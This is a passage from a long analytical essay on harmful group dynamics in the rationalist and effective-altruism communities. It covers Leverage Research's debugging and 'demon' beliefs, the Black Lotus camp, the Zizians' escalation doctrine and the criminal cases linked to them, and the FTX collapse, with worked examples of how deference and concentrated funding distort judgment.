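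Laurenson is friends with some of her sources and shares some of their spiritual beliefs, although she had her article on Leverage fact-checked. In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris calls it a friendly history. In comments reproduced in *Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, Oliver Habryka, who once interned at Leverage and now runs LessWrong, thinks the article emphasizes the wrong dynamics but accepts almost all of its statements as literally true.

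### Connection Theory and debugging

Anders began developing Connection Theory as a graduate student. It holds that people have basic goals and do what they believe will achieve them. This implies that even a self-defeating habit rests on a belief, and that changing the belief should change the habit. To find that belief, staff used "charting", drawing a person's beliefs and actions as boxes connected by arrows. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, charted his discomfort at walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced it to his ideas about whom society considers creepy, and discussed those ideas until they seemed to change. Freeman felt a wave of relaxation and was less anxious in public afterward.

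In another technique, "belief reporting", a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan points out that people could mistake a passing mood for a hidden truth. Someone annoyed with their partner might report not loving them and then end the relationship. Staff used such techniques in "debugging" sessions, some of which lasted six or even ten hours.

Anders argued for doing without controlled trials. He asked Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology labs, to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again. Alterman would hardly need a control group to conclude that the pills worked. The argument holds for the pills because people never float otherwise and any bystander could see it happen. Anxiety, however, comes and goes by itself, often eases when someone listens for hours, and is hard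 for anyone but the sufferer to measure. One researcher charted her cluster headaches in 2016 and told Laurenson eight years later that she no longer lost days to them, but such headaches can also go into remission untreated. To know whether charting helped, Leverage would have needed to track everyone who tried it, including those who got no better.

Outsiders examined the theory at first. Jeff Kaufman's *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (2022) lists two public critiques of a paper on Leverage's website. The first, from 2012, was that the evidence was weak and at odds with established psychology. The second, from 2014, was that the paper counted some predictions as successes when most readers would call them failures. By then Leverage had taken the paper down, and an employee replied that the critic was attacking an obsolete document.

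Kaufman suspects that this reception discouraged Leverage from publishing. Its staff came to feel that outsiders lacked the background to judge the work, and then had no good way to find out whether their discoveries were new or useful. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had joined Leverage to handle communications, gives other reasons in *Updates from Leverage Research* (2019). She says staff preferred to spend their time on further research rather than on explaining it, and some of the research seemed dangerous to share. Kaufman has read the original paper and four later reports, and found nothing to match the breakthroughs that some former staff describe. Anders disagrees, and the two have a $100 charity bet on it. Anders wins if, by October 2032, a Leverage paper drawing mainly on the pre-2019 research has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there.

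### How "demons" went from metaphor to belief

In 2015 a funder introduced some of the staff to an energy healer, and in 2017 to a man Laurenson calls David, who taught "bodywork". The practitioner touched a person lightly, or sometimes only gestured nearby, to change their state of mind. Researchers had found it strangely hard to focus on some parts of their own minds, and bodywork seemed to help them do it. It could also leave people shaking, weeping or sick for days.

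Then they began to compare what they saw. Anders recalls resting a hand on someone and vividly imagining a warehouse with packages on conveyor belts. Two colleagues exclaimed that they had found a warehouse too. The coincidence impressed them, but people who live together and discuss their mental images all day have many chances to pick up one another's. To rule this out, they would have had to write down what they saw before talking about it.

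According to Brennan, researchers came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They first used "demon" as a metaphor for these processes. The idea isn't supernatural, since moods do spread between people. Over time, though, many researchers became convinced that the occult was a real way of manipulating the subconscious. Others preferred the term "intention objects" and disagreed about what the objects were. Leverage's later *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* still describes minds as interconnected through "high-bandwidth non-verbal communication".

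Some groups decided these objects were contagious. James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, helped develop a model in which the objects copied themselves from host to host like a virus. Tee Barnett's colleagues told him he was passing objects to them without knowing it, and asked him to stay away from a good friend. He refused and left the group. He had no way to prove them wrong, because they claimed to sense objects he could not.

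Freeman proposed a simple experiment in which colleagues who thought they could read information from people at a distance would stand on one side of a wall and say whether anyone was on the other. They brought him examples instead, and he could always think of an ordinary way they might have got the information. He still believes they were pursuing something real.

By late 2018, members were in what they called the Intention War, in which factions feared that others were infecting or attacking them. Brennan reports that they fought through occult rituals, and that even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries required working around someone's belief in demons.

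### Kanter's six processes at Leverage

There is little evidence of sacrifice, the first of Kanter's processes, and nobody describes a rule requiring members to give something up. Dama left a physics fellowship in New York, and Emily Crotteau put off a biology doctorate, but both already had doubts about academia, and people also move across the country for ordinary jobs. In the discussion thread *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a visitor who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 recalled people "working" about 80 hours a week.

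Members of the communes Kanter studied often invested by signing over their property. Leverage paid its staff, so most had little money tied up in it. Their larger investment was time, since years of unpublished research are hard to show to another employer. But many of the psychology staff later became coaches, so they could use some of their experience elsewhere. Leaving could also be hard because Leverage's leaders controlled the buildings where many members lived, and some foreigners' visas depended on their jobs.

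Members gave up outside relationships mostly without being told to. Dama had a girlfriend who worked elsewhere, but many people's outside friendships faded because they found work, housing, meals and romance at Leverage, which even handled their mail. Brennan reports that staff also went to fewer rationalist parties because they kept having to defend their employer there. Secrecy made small talk harder too. A friend of several members, writing anonymously in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), says members signed agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything. Leverage replied that it had approved most requests to publish, and that from 2016 staff could write freely about matters unrelated to their work.

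Communion is the best documented of the six. Perhaps half the members lived in the Leverage building. They put on plays, sang sea shanties and went to Denny's at two in the morning, and Crotteau remembers the early years as idyllic. Members also dated one another, and these love affairs did damage at Leverage. In Zablocki's study, too, the communes with the most mutual love broke up most often. In April 2018 an employee involved with Anders discovered that he had secretly begun a romance with another colleague, which Anders described to Laurenson as "the worst thing I've done".

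Debugging fits Kanter's description of mortification, in which members expose their faults to the group. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, Leverage expected paid members to have sessions with a "trainer" who also evaluated their work. Leverage denied this and said charting was always voluntary. A former employee remembered choosing among trainers, none of whom was a manager. Trainers may have expected more than the policy required. Even a voluntary session differs from ordinary therapy if the person hearing about your weaknesses is also a colleague and a housemate. Taking turns at debugging, which Taylor had found missing around MIRI, did not make it safe at Leverage. Brennan describes a trainer who broke people down in six-hour sessions and couldn't sleep because of panic attacks caused by her own sessions.

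Accounts conflict on whether members surrendered their own judgment. The anonymous friend writes that members saw Leverage as the only real chance of saving the world, and that many ranked Anders among its best theorists. A former employee said they felt no pressure to believe either claim. Another told Laurenson that Leverage was the most diverse place they had ever encountered, full of people who thought for themselves. Still, Anders and three other men held the title of "master", and people found it hard to criticize them.

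On July 4, 2018, Crotteau called a meeting about the side effects of bodywork, and colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She recommended slowing down. She says Anders then rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment, while he says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. Money was also at stake, because bodywork impressed funders and Anders had promised Thiel in 2017 that Leverage would find or create ten masters of their disciplines within three years.

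Leverage had plenty of communion and mortification, but its first version lasted only eight years. This fits Sosis and Bressler's finding that heavier demands on members did not clearly help secular communes survive.

### Groups that looked outward and groups that looked inward

Former members can describe Leverage very differently. Brennan's interviewees said that research groups with goals in the outside world, such as the cryptocurrency project Reserve, tended to function better. Even people inside Leverage thought the groups that spent ten hours at a time debugging one another were cultier.

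Freeman, Alterman and several others founded Reserve in 2018 to work on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. They hoped it would earn money for the rest of Leverage, but Reserve launched its token in 2019, too late to provide that money. Freeman still runs the company, and the token had a market value of more than $60 million in June 2026.

Reserve and the psychology groups shared a founder, a pool of recruits and the ambition to change the world, so none of these alone can explain the difference. Their daily work differed, and so did their chances of discovering a mistake. Users notice when a currency doesn't hold its value, but a person may accept a colleague's mistaken chart of their mind and try to live by it.

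But nobody assigned people to groups at random. Someone in distress had more reason to choose psychology, and Leverage, which disliked firing people, moved those who fitted badly from one group to another. Dama's case is a partial exception, since he came for a startup incubator and joined the psychology program only after the incubator fell apart. He got worse there, and still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive. But he had nightmares long before he arrived, and he is only one person. Brennan interviewed ten people about several communities, and all ten knew how things had turned out. Nobody has measured the members' health group by group.

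Even if inward-facing work did cause the harm, it might have done so in two ways. Without outside feedback, a group can hold on to a false theory for years. Long, tense conversations about people's failings could also hurt them directly, even if the theory behind the conversations were true. CFAR also studied the mind and seems to have avoided the worst of this, but it used both outside volunteers and short sessions, so its experience can't separate the two explanations.

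The research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups had difficulty noticing when another was in trouble and could do little to help. The troubled groups grew paranoid about sabotage. Even people who studied outward-looking subjects came under suspicion. In late 2017, a researcher in the sociology department set off an alarm while copying files from a server for her work. It looked like hacking, and she left after the altercation that followed.

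### Zoe Curzi's account and Leverage's inquiry

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage, published an essay about her time there. She described months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and wrote that she had prayed for hours most nights to get rid of demons she felt she had picked up from colleagues. She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and many of the symptoms on a list of after-effects of leaving a cult.

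Former colleagues told Laurenson they were glad Curzi had spoken, but many disputed details of her account. Some admitted using the word "séance" but said she had misrepresented the activity. Curzi also believed that at least one person had suffered a "psychic break". The person she most likely meant denied this to Laurenson, who concluded that there was little evidence of psychotic breaks at Leverage. Laurenson found nobody who claimed that a professional had diagnosed one. Habryka, however, says that several people clearly had psychotic breaks.

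According to LessWrong, Habryka, Rob Bensinger and others offered $100,000 for negative information about Leverage, and later extended the offer to positive information. The original terms gave people a reason to report only bad experiences. Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, published a long defense that December. In passages that Kaufman quotes, she credits the group with an enormous number of theories that many members considered groundbreaking. She also describes how badly the breakup hurt people who had relied on Leverage for their friends, income and romantic prospects.

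Anders offered to reimburse former staff for therapy, and Leverage held an inquiry and published the findings in 2022. Matthew Fallshaw, a board member of Leverage's sister company Paradigm Academy, contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15. Almost all of the 15 called their experience positive overall, though most also described very difficult periods. The inquiry estimated that three to five of about 43 members may have had very negative experiences.

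That estimate is uncertain, because two-thirds of the people contacted did not give an interview, and those who had been hurt had the least reason to confide in a board member of a related company. The interviews are still good evidence that many people valued their time there. Dama and Crotteau, who have since married, took part hoping to hold Leverage to account, and told Laurenson that the result "whitewashed" what had happened.

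Brennan's interviewees were clear that there was no single wrongdoer, and Brennan writes that in the worst groups "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator." This plausibly describes how the harm spread, since the same people gave and received the sessions. But Anders had more power than anyone else to stop it. He had rebuked Crotteau for her warning, and Leverage kept hiring that summer after she suggested a halt.

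Anders eventually closed the organization. He told Laurenson that he decided to after seeing how worn down one of the psychology leaders was. Hesketh-Rowe said in 2019 that it closed because the teams had become hard to coordinate, as each had developed its own culture and plans. At the final meeting, Anders cried as he took down the staff photographs that showed everyone's place in the organization.

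### Black Lotus

Brent Dill mattered much more at Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp with ties to the rationalist community. He led it using ideas from the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension*, which he supposedly understood better than anyone else. He taught that people act from hidden selfish motives. Brennan reports that when a follower objected to Dill's behavior, he would consult several others. If three agreed with the objector and one agreed with Dill, he sent that one to talk to the objector, who never learned that the other three shared the complaint.

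Interviewees told Brennan about sexual boundary violations and people being coerced into taking drugs. Brennan describes Dill as an alleged rapist, and the article includes no reply from Dill. One interviewee said the camp produced beautiful experiences when Dill was away. Another member had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of construction, where he found he could manage a dozen people. Black Lotus had an outward-facing project that did some members good, but it did not protect them from Dill.

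In the 2021 discussion of Curzi's essay, a commenter raised the allegation that CFAR's leaders knew Dill was causing serious harm and tolerated it. Another commenter cited CFAR's public statement that it had not known about the abuse, had acted quickly after learning of it, and should have found out sooner. Anna Salamon wrote that she should have been "much quicker on the uptake about Brent".

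## The Zizians: a breakaway group linked to killings

The Zizians, like Leverage, came out of the rationalist community, but they are a much smaller group. Authorities link them to six violent deaths, including those of two members. Brennan describes them as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists (transhumanists hope to overcome the limits of the human body through technology). Outsiders named the group after "Ziz", the pen name of Jack LaSota, whom authorities call the leader. LaSota's lawyers told the San Mateo Daily Journal that she avoids the term "Zizians" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Prosecutors have not charged her with causing any of the deaths.

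### From a protest to a shootout

LaSota moved to the Bay Area in the mid-2010s, hoping to help make AI safe. She read LessWrong and attended CFAR events, but by 2019 she had turned against CFAR and MIRI. She and her friends accused them of discriminating against transgender women and of giving in to a blackmailer. No court has upheld either accusation. That November, LaSota and three others protested in masks and robes at a Sonoma County campground where CFAR was holding a reunion, and police arrested them. One of the four was Alexander Leatham, a promising math student. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) reports that Leatham's life began to unravel after the arrest. Authorities allege that LaSota later faked her death to escape the charges, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*,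 an Associated Press overview from February 2026.

By 2022 several members were living on Curtis Lind's property in Vallejo, north of San Francisco, and had fallen out with him over unpaid rent. The Independent reports that prosecutors accuse Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, of attacking Lind with knives and a samurai sword in November 2022. Lind survived, and shot dead a third member, Emma Borhanian.

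The next deaths were in Pennsylvania, where someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in the head in their bedroom late on December 31, 2022. It was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter, Michelle Zajko, who had been estranged from them for about a year. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, her mother had texted her a few hours earlier to say she was sorry about the rift, and got no answer. A neighbor's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving and a voice that seemed to shout "Mom!"

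Prosecutors did not charge Zajko with the two murders until June 2026. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, said he was certain that she had been in the house and had arranged the killings, but that he didn't know who had helped her and could hardly speculate about why. "We don't have a smoking gun," he said, according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). Zajko denies any part in the deaths and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. Police found two shell casings near the bodies but no gun.

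In January 2025, someone killed Lind, who was to be the main witness against Leatham and Dao. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, who belonged to the same circle. A few days later, on January 20, Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Coventry, Vermont, near the Canadian border. Teresa Youngblut was driving, and her passenger was Felix Bauckholt, a German citizen. Investigators say Youngblut got out, drew a pistol and shot agent David Maland without warning. They say another agent then wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt, who was trying to draw a gun.

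Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official version. They say that officers had been watching her for six days, and that the shooting came near the end of a 36-minute stop, after agents had forced the pair out of the car (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026) reports the defense's claim that agents wanted to detain the two for "alien smuggling" although they knew that Bauckholt had a valid visa. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) reports that the defense also questions whether the officers have been accurate and forthright.

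On February 16, 2025, police in western Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, after a landowner found them living in box trucks.

### Where the cases stand

Seven people face charges. The table gives the latest stage that court reporting shows for each of them.

| Person | Charges | Response | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack LaSota | Federal: possessing guns as a fugitive. Maryland: trespassing, gun and drug offenses. Pennsylvania: obstructing the Zajko investigation | Not guilty plea to the federal charge | November 2026: preparing to represent herself in the federal case |
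| Michelle Zajko | Pennsylvania: two first-degree murders, conspiracy, burglary. Federal, in Vermont: lying to buy guns. Maryland: trespassing, gun and drug offenses, resisting arrest | Denies killing her parents | June 2026: in jail in Maryland, all cases pending |
| Daniel Blank | Maryland: trespassing, gun and drug offenses | His lawyer has tried to distance him from the others | June 2026: case pending |
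| Teresa Youngblut | Federal: murdering Maland, assaulting two other agents, two counts of brandishing a gun | Not guilty pleas to all four charges | September 2026: awaiting trial, with a possible death sentence |
| Maximilian Snyder | California: murdering Lind | No comment from his lawyer | February 2026: in jail awaiting trial |
| Alexander Leatham | California: attempted murder of Lind, and Borhanian's death | Calls the case a "show trial" | February 2026: awaiting trial after several postponements |
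| Suri Dao | California: attempted murder of Lind, and Borhanian's death | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty | February 2026: case on hold for competency hearings |

As of those dates, no court had convicted any of the seven over the deaths. Leatham and Dao face charges over Borhanian's death, even though Lind fired the shot, because prosecutors say it resulted from their attack. Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult’ murder case* (2025) reported that a judge had confirmed their trial date, but another judge soon halted Dao's part of the trial. A Maryland trooper wrote that Blank was under investigation for the Pennsylvania killings, but Pennsylvania prosecutors had not charged him when they charged Zajko.

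LaSota's federal charge carries up to 15 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. In March 2026 her lawyer asked for a competency assessment. He said that she equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring, according to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026). LaSota told the judge she wanted to represent herself. In November she was about to do so, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

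On September 28, 2026, Youngblut's case had its first hearing in more than a year. Judge Christina Reiss complained about how slowly the government was sharing evidence and scheduled another hearing for November 23 (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

### A split over living up to the doctrine

In sociological terms, the Zizians began more like a sect than a cult. They kept much of the rationalists' teaching, including the danger from AI and the duty to act on arguments one finds convincing, but accused the leading organizations of not living by it. The clearest example is the blackmail accusation. MIRI's researchers had worked on theories of rational choice in which giving in to a blackmailer can be a mistake, so MIRI would have broken its own rule if it had paid one, as LaSota alleged.

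The schism was odd in other ways. Denominations tend to split when someone tries to tighten control over them, but the rationalist community has no membership roll and nobody with the power to impose a doctrine. CFAR could do little more than bar people from its events. The dissidents also took very few people with them, and the community they left carried on much as before.

The split changed the dissidents' own lives. Brennan's interviewees said the main sign that someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months and then appeared in a news article as a murder suspect. Zajko had a master's degree and had done research internships at leading children's hospitals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025) traces her path into the group through online chatrooms. By the end of 2022 she was living in Vermont and not answering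 her mother.

Police attention probably made leaving harder still. A Zizian who left after the Vallejo attack risked having to testify against friends or becoming a defendant, while someone who left Leverage lost friends and an apartment. That could be one reason nobody seems to have left.

### "Always escalate"

Brennan's interviewees said the Zizians believed an obscure version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. Decision theory is the study of how to choose well. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that if others can predict your behavior, you should follow the policy that works best when they predict it, even if a different act looks better in the moment.

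Blackmail is the standard example. Suppose someone demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose release would cost you $10,000. Once the demand has arrived, paying is cheaper. But if you are sure to refuse, a blackmailer who can predict you perfectly and only wants money won't threaten you, so you keep the $1,000 you would otherwise lose each time.

The Zizians seem to have extended this reasoning from refusing blackmail to fighting back as hard as possible against any threat, as though that would deter everyone. That doesn't follow, because refusing blackmail works only when the blackmailer expects the refusal and so never makes the threat. A landlord seeking rent or an officer making a traffic stop hasn't worked out the other person's decision theory beforehand. They act anyway, and the person committed to escalating then has to follow through.

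Suppose, using made-up numbers, that backing down does you 1 unit of harm (a ruined afternoon, or a month of looking for somewhere else to live) and a gunfight does 10,000. Always escalating would then make sense only if it scared off all but one in 10,000 of the people who would otherwise have confronted you. This counts only the harm to you, not to the landlord. If both sides always escalate, every quarrel that starts becomes a fight to the death.

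The rule also depends on what counts as a threat. According to The Banner, LaSota said at her arraignment that the government intended genocide against transgender people, and Leatham said much the same about her own hearing in California. Someone who believes that can see a routine police order as the start of a killing. One of Brennan's interviewees, familiar with the group, thought that believing the fate of the world was at stake also made it hard to tell important things from trivial ones, so that a gunfight with the police could feel about as momentous as an argument over who washed the dishes.

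### Did the beliefs cause the violence?

Brennan writes that many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary. In their view, control comes from threats, lost sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader, and the doctrine is mostly a rationalization. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted this was wrong about the groups they knew. They thought isolation had made things worse, but that the beliefs were the core problem.

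Brennan's first argument against seeing the Zizians' doctrine as only a rationalization is about timing. Members seriously argued for their decision theory long before there were any weapons, so they can't have invented it afterward as an excuse. This doesn't show that the belief was enough by itself to cause violence, because over the same years members were also withdrawing from everyone who might have talked them out of it.

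Snyder's case is harder to explain mainly by social control. Before his arrest he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If that is right, it is difficult to see how she could have kept him from sleeping, cut him off from his friends or threatened him. If he did kill Lind, he would have to have been influenced mainly by an argument he read online.

Even if Snyder had little contact with LaSota, he was close to at least one person in the group, since he and Youngblut had applied for a marriage license in Washington state in November 2024. Lind's death also removed the main witness against two of the group's members, and people have killed witnesses to help their friends without being influenced by any decision theory. Unless a jury acquits him, Snyder's case weakens the claim that a leader must control followers in person, but it leaves open whether he acted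 on an idea, out of loyalty, or both.

Brennan writes that the Zizians got into a shootout with the police in Vermont because they believed in escalating, but this also assumes the version of events that Youngblut's lawyers are contesting. Scholars of new religious movements such as Catherine Wessinger have also pointed to a cause outside the group, the way authorities handle people who already expect persecution. Officers followed Youngblut for days before the stop, but nobody has established how she interpreted this.

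Beliefs and isolation are hard to separate here. The Zizians thought that one half of the brain could sleep while the other stayed awake, and Brennan suspects that their attempts to do this left them less able to reason. The academics list sleep loss as a method of control, but the Zizians may have inflicted it on themselves because of a belief. Brennan's sources may also be biased. They come mostly from a community that prides itself on acting on ideas, so they may be quicker than a sociologist to attribute a killing to ideas.

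To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find people who accepted the escalation rule but kept their jobs and friends, and others who lived with the group without accepting it. Many rationalists accept the narrower argument about blackmail and have never attacked anyone. Other people read LaSota's blog and did not act on it. Nobody has counted either group or knows how many of the blog's readers came to believe in escalation.

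Brennan could talk to people who had been inside Leverage and Black Lotus, but the Zizians have no former members, and Brennan calls anything written about their inner life speculative. The seven defendants have strong reasons to say little or to deny everything. Zajko, the most talkative of them, wrote a 20-page statement from jail denying any crime and accusing the newspapers of lying, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025). Outsiders don't know whether LaSota gave anyone orders. Almost any theory of violent groups can be made to fit so few people and a handful of violent episodes that may not all have had the same cause.

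## Effective altruism and FTX: deference and dependence on a few funders

Most effective altruists have ordinary jobs and homes, and they face far fewer demands from the movement than Leverage's staff faced. But those who work on preventing catastrophes rely heavily on one another's judgment and on money from very few donors. For most of 2022, one of those donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A US court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud, as Forkast reported.

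### A donor and an example

Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give", that is, to take a highly paid job and donate the money. He became a trader, and in 2017 he started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organizations. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), they planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Nearly all the early staff were effective altruists, and so were the two main backers. One of these backers, Jaan Tallinn, who had also funded Leverage, lent Alameda $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether.

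Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and soon became a billionaire. Effective altruists could point to him as proof that earning to give worked. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization, interviewed him for three and a half hours. *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique from 2023, complains that people asked for his views on everything from AI safety to theories of history, although his only distinction was having made a lot of money. In Weber's account of charismatic leadership, followers can take a fortune as proof of a leader's gift.

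Bankman-Fried's donations also looked like a costly signal of altruism, because few selfish people give away millions. But prosecutors said that some of the money he gave to charity belonged to FTX's customers, which would mean that he did not bear the full cost himself.

### What the Future Fund paid for

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Announcing the Future Fund* lists a team of four, led by the philosopher Nick Beckstead and including MacAskill. The fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) noted that even the lower figure would make it comparable to Open Philanthropy, until then the movement's largest funder.

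In about four months the fund made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. AI work received 76 of them, worth about $20 million. The largest share, $34 million, went to building up effective altruism itself.

| How the fund chose | All grants | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 "regrantors" recommended projects from budgets of their own | 168, worth $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
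| Staff picked from over 1,700 applications to an open call | 69, worth $27 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff funded projects they already knew about | 25, worth $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |

The FTX Future Fund usually decided on a regrantor's proposal within 72 hours, while a university researcher may wait months for a decision on a government grant. Applicants to the open call had three weeks to apply, which favored people who already followed the movement and had a project in mind. By September the fund had promised $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). TIME calculated that about $33 million went to organizations connected to MacAskill.

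### The warnings

In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other Alameda executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

TIME reports that Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken sole ownership of the firm despite promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay, recalls that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". None of those who gave the warnings say they foresaw a fraud on the scale of FTX's. MacAskill, Beckstead and Bankman-Fried declined to answer TIME's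 detailed questions, and Karnofsky did not respond.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says people who had left Alameda described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, a poor manager and unwilling to settle for a lower return. His list doesn't include dishonesty, and a reader asked him why it differed from TIME's. He says he believed their prediction that Alameda would fail. When Alameda and FTX flourished, he concluded that the people who left had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of them traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or accepted its grants, which seemed to confirm his conclusion. Several people who had left or cut their investment told him a draft of this account was accurate.

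One former employee explained that, after FTX's success, saying anything harsher about Bankman-Fried would have felt like refusing to learn from events. MacAskill was therefore partly counting the same evidence twice. FTX's apparent success, much of which was fraudulent, reassured him directly, and it also reassured the former critics, which reassured him again. A commenter on MacAskill's post added that people who stayed on good terms with FTX also kept their access to its money, so their conduct was weak evidence of whether they trusted its founder.

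In November 2021, another commenter estimated that FTX's customers had a 10 percent chance per year of losing their money, then lowered the estimate to 5 percent in March 2022. The commenter was thinking of hacks and bad investments rather than fraud, and remembers sharing several worries with someone who later forgot most of them. People in the same discussion disagreed about whose job it had been to collect such information. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* asks whether movement leaders also ignored a warning, posted in their Slack group four months before the collapse, that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation.

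The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* argues that effective altruism's leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings. Professional investors also missed the fraud, but these leaders had heard directly from people who had worked with Bankman-Fried and quit, and they could have kept some distance from him without suspecting a crime.

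### November 2022

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone. The Future Fund's team resigned at once and, in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues), apologized to grantees for the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" many of them were in. Anyone who had left a job because of a promised grant might never receive the money, and grantees who had already been paid had to worry that FTX's bankruptcy estate would demand it back.

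Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, eventually paid the FTX estate $26,786,503. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), this equaled everything the charity had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Organizations that had never taken FTX money were affected too, because more applicants now competed for the remaining funds. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), which mostly makes small grants to individuals, wrote that the movement had lost a substantial fraction of its funding, so each grant now meant giving up more valuable uses of the money.

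### Ten endorsements from two judgments

Deference is often sensible, because nobody can personally check every claim about AI, pandemics and a donor's accounts, and asking a better-informed friend is usually better than guessing. It goes wrong when several people repeat one person's judgment and others count each repetition as an independent judgment.

Suppose a newcomer asks ten members of a movement whether a donor is honest, and all ten say yes. Ana has worked with the donor, and Ben has gone through the donor's books. Four of the others are repeating Ana's view, and the other four are repeating Ben's. Assume that anyone who investigates is right 70 percent of the time, and that the newcomer initially thinks honesty and dishonesty are equally likely.

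| | If all ten had investigated | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that every investigator would approve a dishonest donor | About 6 in a million | 9 in 100 |
| How confident the newcomer should be that the donor is honest | More than 99.9 percent | About 84 percent |

If the donor is honest, Ana and Ben will both say so 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the donor is dishonest, both will be fooled 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Two approvals are thus about five times as likely if the donor is honest. That is decent evidence, but the other eight endorsements add nothing to it, and there is still roughly a one-in-six chance that the donor is dishonest.

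The newcomer tells other people that the donor is honest and becomes the eleventh endorser. Ana hears that everybody agrees with her and grows more confident, although much of what she hears is her own opinion repeated. If she later changes her mind and tells only a friend, the people who copied her will keep vouching for the donor.

Beliefs about the world can spread in the same way. *Doing EA Better* (2023) argues that newcomers to the study of existential risk (threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential) quickly adopt a "canon" of approved works. They then speak confidently about fields without realizing how much the experts disagree. Many of these works are blog posts whose writers never meant them to be authoritative.

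In a comment on *Personal reflections on FTX*, someone who had interviewed Bankman-Fried described a small example of deference. The interviewer thought his idea of putting Twitter on a blockchain sounded daft, but hesitated to dismiss it because Bankman-Fried seemed to know far more about the technology. The interviewer still defends this kind of deference, which is reasonable for someone who says openly that they haven't checked the idea. But a listener who hears only that the interviewer took the idea seriously may wrongly assume the interviewer had checked it.

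### How a funder steers research without giving orders

A researcher with six months of savings may slightly prefer an unusual question to a familiar one but think the familiar one has twice the chance of a grant. That researcher will probably propose the familiar one. If twenty others reason the same way, the grantmaker receives many similar proposals and may conclude that the field considers this the important question. The people who win grants train students, and some of those students become grantmakers. Everyone involved can be sincere, and the funder rarely has to reject an unusual proposal because few people submit one.

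*Doing EA Better* describes this from the applicants' side. The critique says grantmakers prefer "value-aligned" people, meaning those who accept a whole set of philosophical and political views as well as wanting to do good. Someone with an important idea that might look like an attack on those views would therefore be wise to drop it.

Having more funders helps only if they judge independently. Suppose each funder mistakenly rejects 70 percent of good but unusual projects. With one funder, 70 percent of these projects go unfunded. With five who judge independently, about 17 percent do, because all five have to make the same mistake. If four of them follow the fifth, the figure goes back to 70 percent.

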